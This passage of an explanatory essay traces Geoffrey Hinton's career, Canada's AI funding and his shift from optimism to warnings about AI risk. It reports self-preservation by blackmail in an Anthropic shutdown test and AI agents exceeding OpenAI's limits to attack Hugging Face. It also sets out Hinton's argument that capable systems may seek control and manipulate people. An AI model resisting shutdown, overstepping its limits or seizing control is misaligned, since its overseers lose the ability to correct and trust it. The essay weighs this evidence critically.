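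Toronto therefore deserves much of the credit for proving that neural networks worked, but much less for inventing them. CIFAR's share is harder to measure, but its $2.5 million was small by later standards. Google paid more than 17 times as much for three people from Hinton's group, so even a modest contribution would have made CIFAR's funding an excellent investment.

### From brain drain to the Vector Institute

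Canada had paid for much of the research, but an American company bought the result. Other purchases and job offers followed. In The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, Foteini Agrafioti, who later ran the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, recalls that American companies "stepped in" to hire Canadian students and professors once machine learning had proved successful, and an exodus began. By early 2018, according to Onstad, even new graduates could reportedly earn US$300,000 to US$500,000 a year in Silicon Valley.

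University administrators and Canadian executives lobbied for a response. In its March 2017 budget, the federal government gave CIFAR $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, 50 times what CIFAR had committed to Hinton's programme in 2004. CIFAR calls it the world's first national AI strategy. The strategy supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, where Hinton was chief scientific adviser.

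According to Hinton's slides, Jordan Jacobs, Tomi Poutanen and the Toronto professor Rich Zemel set out to raise the money. They soon had $50 million from Ontario, about $40 million from the federal strategy and about $80 million from industry, "with almost no strings attached!" Ontario added about $20 million for training, bringing the total to roughly $190 million. The Logic's *The Vector Institute at five* gives $135 million, close to Hinton's total without the federal and training money.

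One goal in the slides was to "stop the brain drain". Vector would employ research scientists, help pay professors' salaries, top up the pay of people companies might otherwise hire away, and support many more graduate students. It also aimed to help local companies and encourage new ones. The Logic describes Vector as an attempt to catch up before Canada became "little more than a Google branch plant".

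Google was nevertheless one of Vector's sponsors, and Hinton was a Google employee, affiliated with the Google Brain branch that the company opened in Toronto the same year. Raquel Urtasun, one of Vector's most important early recruits, split her time between the institute and Uber, where she worked on self-driving cars. These arrangements kept researchers in Toronto, where they could teach and perhaps start companies later, but did much less to keep ownership of their work in Canada. Vector's founders probably had little choice, given what American companies were paying.

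Some of the researchers did start Canadian companies. Nick Frosst took Hinton's undergraduate course, worked for him at Google's laboratory and then co-founded Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. Urtasun founded Waabi, a self-driving company. Toronto Global also points to the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme for start-ups, whose 2016 AI group included three companies that later passed $1 billion in value. Toronto Global exists to attract investment, so it will choose its examples carefully.

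Benjamin Bergen, the outgoing president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, told The Logic in 2025 that "we absolutely missed some big opportunities in AI development". He wanted better strategies for owning and selling the products of Canadian research. The same article cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which Canada ranked near the bottom for AI training and literacy, despite decades of support for its researchers.

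The federal strategy still focuses on researchers. The Logic (2026) reported that CIFAR awarded the last $24 million of its $162.2 million for research chairs on 21 May 2026. The chairs help universities pay for AI professors and their laboratories. The money went to 42 professors at nine universities and brought the number of chairs to 143. The government had not yet announced its updated national strategy.

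## What Hinton said about AI's future in 2015 and since

Allen's article gave both sides of the debate over AI's dangers, but the lines ArnoldIT quotes from that passage are about work rather than machines taking control. Allen summarized the more hopeful side as believing that AI would "augment, not replace".

Allen was summarising the field in these lines, so they don't show what Hinton thought. In other interviews that year, Hinton was excited about the technology and gloomy about governments. He also thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, was a long way off.

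### Hinton's own forecasts in 2015

In May 2015, a month after the article, Hinton told the Guardian that Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015), which reported the interview, explains that Google was trying to encode thoughts as sequences of numbers called "thought vectors". Sentences with the same meaning should have similar numbers even when their words differ, which makes the technique useful for translation. Hinton believed thought vectors could give machines something like human "common sense" within a decade. He also expected people to grow attached to such machines, like the man in the film *Her* who falls in love with his digital assistant.

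He was just as optimistic in that year's University of Toronto Magazine feature, which reports his view that machine learning would do more good than harm. Asked whether it would transform everything, he replied, "Yes. And quite soon." He called consciousness "a pre-scientific term" and compared it to the "life force" that biologists gave up once they understood DNA. He argued that if the brain is a machine, then another machine that recognises patterns and learns from its mistakes can really think, not just appear to. When a reader asked on the magazine's website whether a machine that read *Anna Karenina* would understand the heroine's feelings before her death, Hinton answered, "Yes, eventually."

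Hinton's worries in 2015 were about the people who would use AI. He refused money from the US military, but he knew he could not stop the military from using his ideas. He was blunter at a Royal Society conference, in a conversation with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. *Horikoshi among us today* (2015), a blog post, quotes the exchange from a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

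Hinton was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Hinton used to quote the line when people asked why he worked on AI, according to Alpañés (2026) in the El País article *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The answer is honest and rather alarming, though it is easier to give about a machine that is 55 years away.

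Hinton's public position changed little over the next few years. In 2017 he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. By 2018, at least, he held the view that Allen had summed up as "augment, not replace". He predicted that year that AI would take over more and more routine tasks and would know a lot about what its user wanted to do, "but it's not going to replace you".

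### Did machines get common sense?

Hinton forecast that machines would have common sense within a decade, a period that ended in May 2025. They had a long way to go when he made the forecast. He showed the University of Toronto Magazine reporter a program that captioned photographs. Given a photograph of three different kinds of pizza slice on a stove, it produced "Two pizzas on top of a stove-top oven". Hinton said this was wrong but in the ballpark, and that older programs would have had no chance.

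By 2023 Hinton was giving jokes to ChatGPT, and it could explain why they were funny. He says in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* that this was "way more reasoning" than researchers had expected a few years earlier. A joke is a fair test of common sense because explaining one requires knowing what people would normally expect. In May 2023 he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was starting to do commonsense reasoning.

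Current models do much more. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast Hinton recorded that October, he told GPT about an idea he had 30 years earlier for an algorithm. Within minutes, GPT designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, which used to take a week. Hinton still had to choose the question and interpret the answer.

Hinton's forecast was right, and perhaps a little cautious. He was also broadly right about the method, since language models do represent words and sentences as long lists of numbers. They still make mistakes that no sensible person would, so their common sense is not quite human. But Hinton did well to get this close over ten years, especially as most people in 2015 would have found the prediction absurd.

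His other forecast of 2015 looks much worse, at least to Hinton himself, who no longer expects to wait until anything like 2070.

### Why he changed his mind

Hinton, then 75, announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He gave his age as part of the reason, and he also wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he was then receiving a request to talk every two minutes. At a conference that week, he said that Google had done nothing wrong in developing AI and that competition between companies and countries made its development inevitable.

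Until shortly before then, Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Goodyear writes in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that Hinton once did not expect it in our lifetimes. In March 2023 he said general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years away, and he told Toronto Life that AI might be smarter than people in five to 20 years.

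ChatGPT's jokes were one reason, and a comparison between computers and brains was the other. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton made this comparison at the same conference. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But language models had far fewer connections than a brain and, by his estimate, held a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. He concluded that digital systems might be better at learning.

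Part of their advantage is that they can share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a neural network with the same weights and gives each copy a different 1,000 books. Backpropagation computes corrections to each copy's weights. Because the weights match, the company can average the corrections and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from a million books. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. If Hinton learns a lot about quantum mechanics, he has to explain it to you in words, which he called "a long, painful process".

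"Whenever one learns anything, all the others know it," he said. That is true of copies training together, but it exaggerates what happens when the public uses a chatbot, because its weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. Brains also remain much better at learning from few examples. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. Hinton's argument survives both objections, because a system that learns less efficiently than a person can still end up knowing more if it learns from far more data.

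### Why a machine might want control

Greater intelligence alone does not make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also argued that a capable system may try to gain control. A system that can set its own sub-goals will choose ones that help it reach its main goal. An assistant asked to get someone to Paris, for instance, will set itself the sub-goal of finding a ticket. More control helps with almost any goal, so a system may seek it whatever people asked it to do. If the system is also much cleverer than people, they may not be able to stop it.

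Hinton said an AI model would not need a body, because one that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would know how to manipulate people and could persuade them to pull the levers for it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was still making this argument in September 2026. He said then that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

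The first half of the argument is strong because it assumes only that a system is good at working out how to reach its goals, not that it has malice or human-like emotions. The second half is less certain, since a machine might have limited goals, care about staying within its instructions, or find that asking permission works better than seizing control. Hinton's case depends on how reliably developers can build machines like that, and he does not think they know how.

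### Objections from colleagues

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic among Hinton's old colleagues. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself, because humans got that desire from evolution and nobody has to put it into a machine. This is a good reply to people who assume that intelligence always brings ambition, but a weaker one to Hinton. Even without that desire, a machine could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail at its task.

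Hinton also answered LeCun with evidence. In a July 2025 interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that language models were already behaving in worrying ways, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The best-known example came from a test in which Anthropic placed its model Claude in a fictional company and gave it a secret it could use to blackmail a fictional engineer. The test shows that a model can choose blackmail in a situation designed to encourage it, but provides little evidence of how often a model would do so at work.

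Nick Frosst, the Cohere co-founder who worked under Hinton at Google, told Hemmadi in 2024 that Hinton is "rightfully credited as the creator of the modern field of AI", but he doesn't share Hinton's fears. Frosst has argued that predicting the next word is very different from what people do, and that today's methods will not produce human-level intelligence. He sells language models, so he has an interest in people finding them useful and harmless. His argument has also become harder to make as models trained with these methods have gone from explaining jokes to running experiments.

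Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to Hinton's timing. WebJosh's *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*, a repost of a news report from May 2023, describes people who had warned earlier as "a little miffed" by the coverage of his "last minute conversion". Some of them had risked their jobs, and Timnit Gebru lost hers at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. When CNN asked Hinton about such critics, he said their concerns were less existentially serious than his own.

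That reply was tactless and does not answer the complaint. His better defence is that he could not have warned people about a danger he did not yet believe in. This works for superintelligence, which he had thought was decades away, but not for the misuse of AI by governments, which he was already predicting in 2015 while he worked for Google and enjoyed the research.

### Putting a number on it

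Hinton first estimated a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, without giving a date. In December 2024 he put the chance at 10 to 20% within three decades. By July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch. Humanity could survive a catastrophe, so the last figure may reflect a broader question rather than greater pessimism.

Hinton's timetable got shorter. In April 2025 he told CBS that superintelligence had a good chance of arriving within ten years. That same month he compared AI to a tiger cub that is charming now, and said you should worry unless you can be sure it won't turn on you when it grows up (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

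In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Hinton's reply in a Guardian interview published on 13 October. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

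Huang is right about the number, which didn't come from any experiment or calculation and is best read as a rough statement of how worried Hinton is. But Huang is wrong about the predictions, as the one on common sense shows, though Hinton has made bad ones too. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later.

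The bus comparison is flawed because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, while giving up AI would mean giving up its benefits in medicine and science. Hinton himself said on the October podcast that nobody is going to stop developing AI, and he wants something closer to a safety check than to abandoning it.

Eight days after the Guardian interview, El País quoted Hinton giving a very different figure in the headline of Alpañés's article: "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us." The headline gives no time limit or conditions, so it is weak evidence that Hinton had become much less worried in a week. It is better evidence that nobody should rely heavily on any of his percentages. Even 1% would be an enormous risk to everybody's life, and his case for regulation would hardly change.

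### What he wants done

In 2023 Hinton said he had no "nice, simple solution" to promote, though he wished he did. In August 2024 he backed a specific measure, signing a letter in support of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies assess the risks of their most expensive models before releasing them. The letter called this the "bare minimum", but the governor vetoed the bill.

A year later he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". According to Fortune (2026), developers would build models with a drive to protect people instead of gaining power over them. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet the baby largely gets its way. The proposal brings Hinton closer to LeCun, because both would rely on engineers to give machines the right motives. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, or how to check that it has worked.

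His proposals of autumn 2026 are more practical. On 16 September he addressed a briefing for US senators and, according to Huxiu, came away slightly more hopeful about politicians, although he noted that the senators who attended were the ones already worried. He liked an idea raised there of treating advanced AI like a new drug. Before release, a company would have to produce evidence that its model was safe, and independent experts would have to assess it. Companies now mostly test their own models, release them and deal with the problems afterwards.

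On the day the Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to oversee AI models that can hack. The body would set standards for containing these models and record when containment fails. The request followed an incident in which AI agents got past OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hinton told the Guardian that people had dismissed rogue agents that communicate with one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The incident is stronger evidence than the blackmail test because nobody staged it. It shows that agents will cross boundaries, but not that they would try to take control from people altogether.

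Hinton said of the "alien beings" that people are creating, "We only have a couple of years to adapt to that." A week earlier, he had told the podcast that governments had perhaps one or two years to prepare if models keep improving quickly and start to help build their successors. He did not mean that people had only that long to live.

### What he reversed and what he kept

Hinton earlier said of AI that "it's not going to replace you", but he has since reversed his view on jobs. University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* describes a talk he gave after leaving Google, in which he listed unemployment among six risks of AI. Some economists argue that new technology changes jobs instead of abolishing them. Hinton replied that superintelligence would be "a new situation that never happened before", so the history of earlier machines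 is little comfort. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, reports his forecast that AI would become able to "replace many other jobs" in the coming year.

In 2015, Hinton expected AI's good to outweigh its harm. Alpañés writes that Hinton now regrets his life's work to some extent, and TechRadar took the title of *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* from another of his remarks. He has also stopped quoting Oppenheimer.

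Hinton's distrust of governments and armies long predates his fear of superintelligence. It was one reason he moved to Canada in 1987, and it motivated his bleak remarks to Bostrom, his call for a weapons ban and his inclusion of "battle robots" in his list of six risks. In October 2026 he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" who understands "almost nothing" about AI. He also blames the economic system. In September 2025 he said that rich people will use AI to replace workers and that this is "not AI's fault".

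Hinton also remains sure that machines can think. In 2015 this belief excited him, and he told a sceptical reader that a machine would eventually understand *Anna Karenina*. His present fears depend on the same belief, because there would be less reason to expect neural networks to outwit people if they only imitated understanding. In Tenerife in October 2026, he was more concerned about whether people would understand the machines. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports his prediction that AI will one day tell us things we cannot follow, just as rats cannot follow prime numbers.
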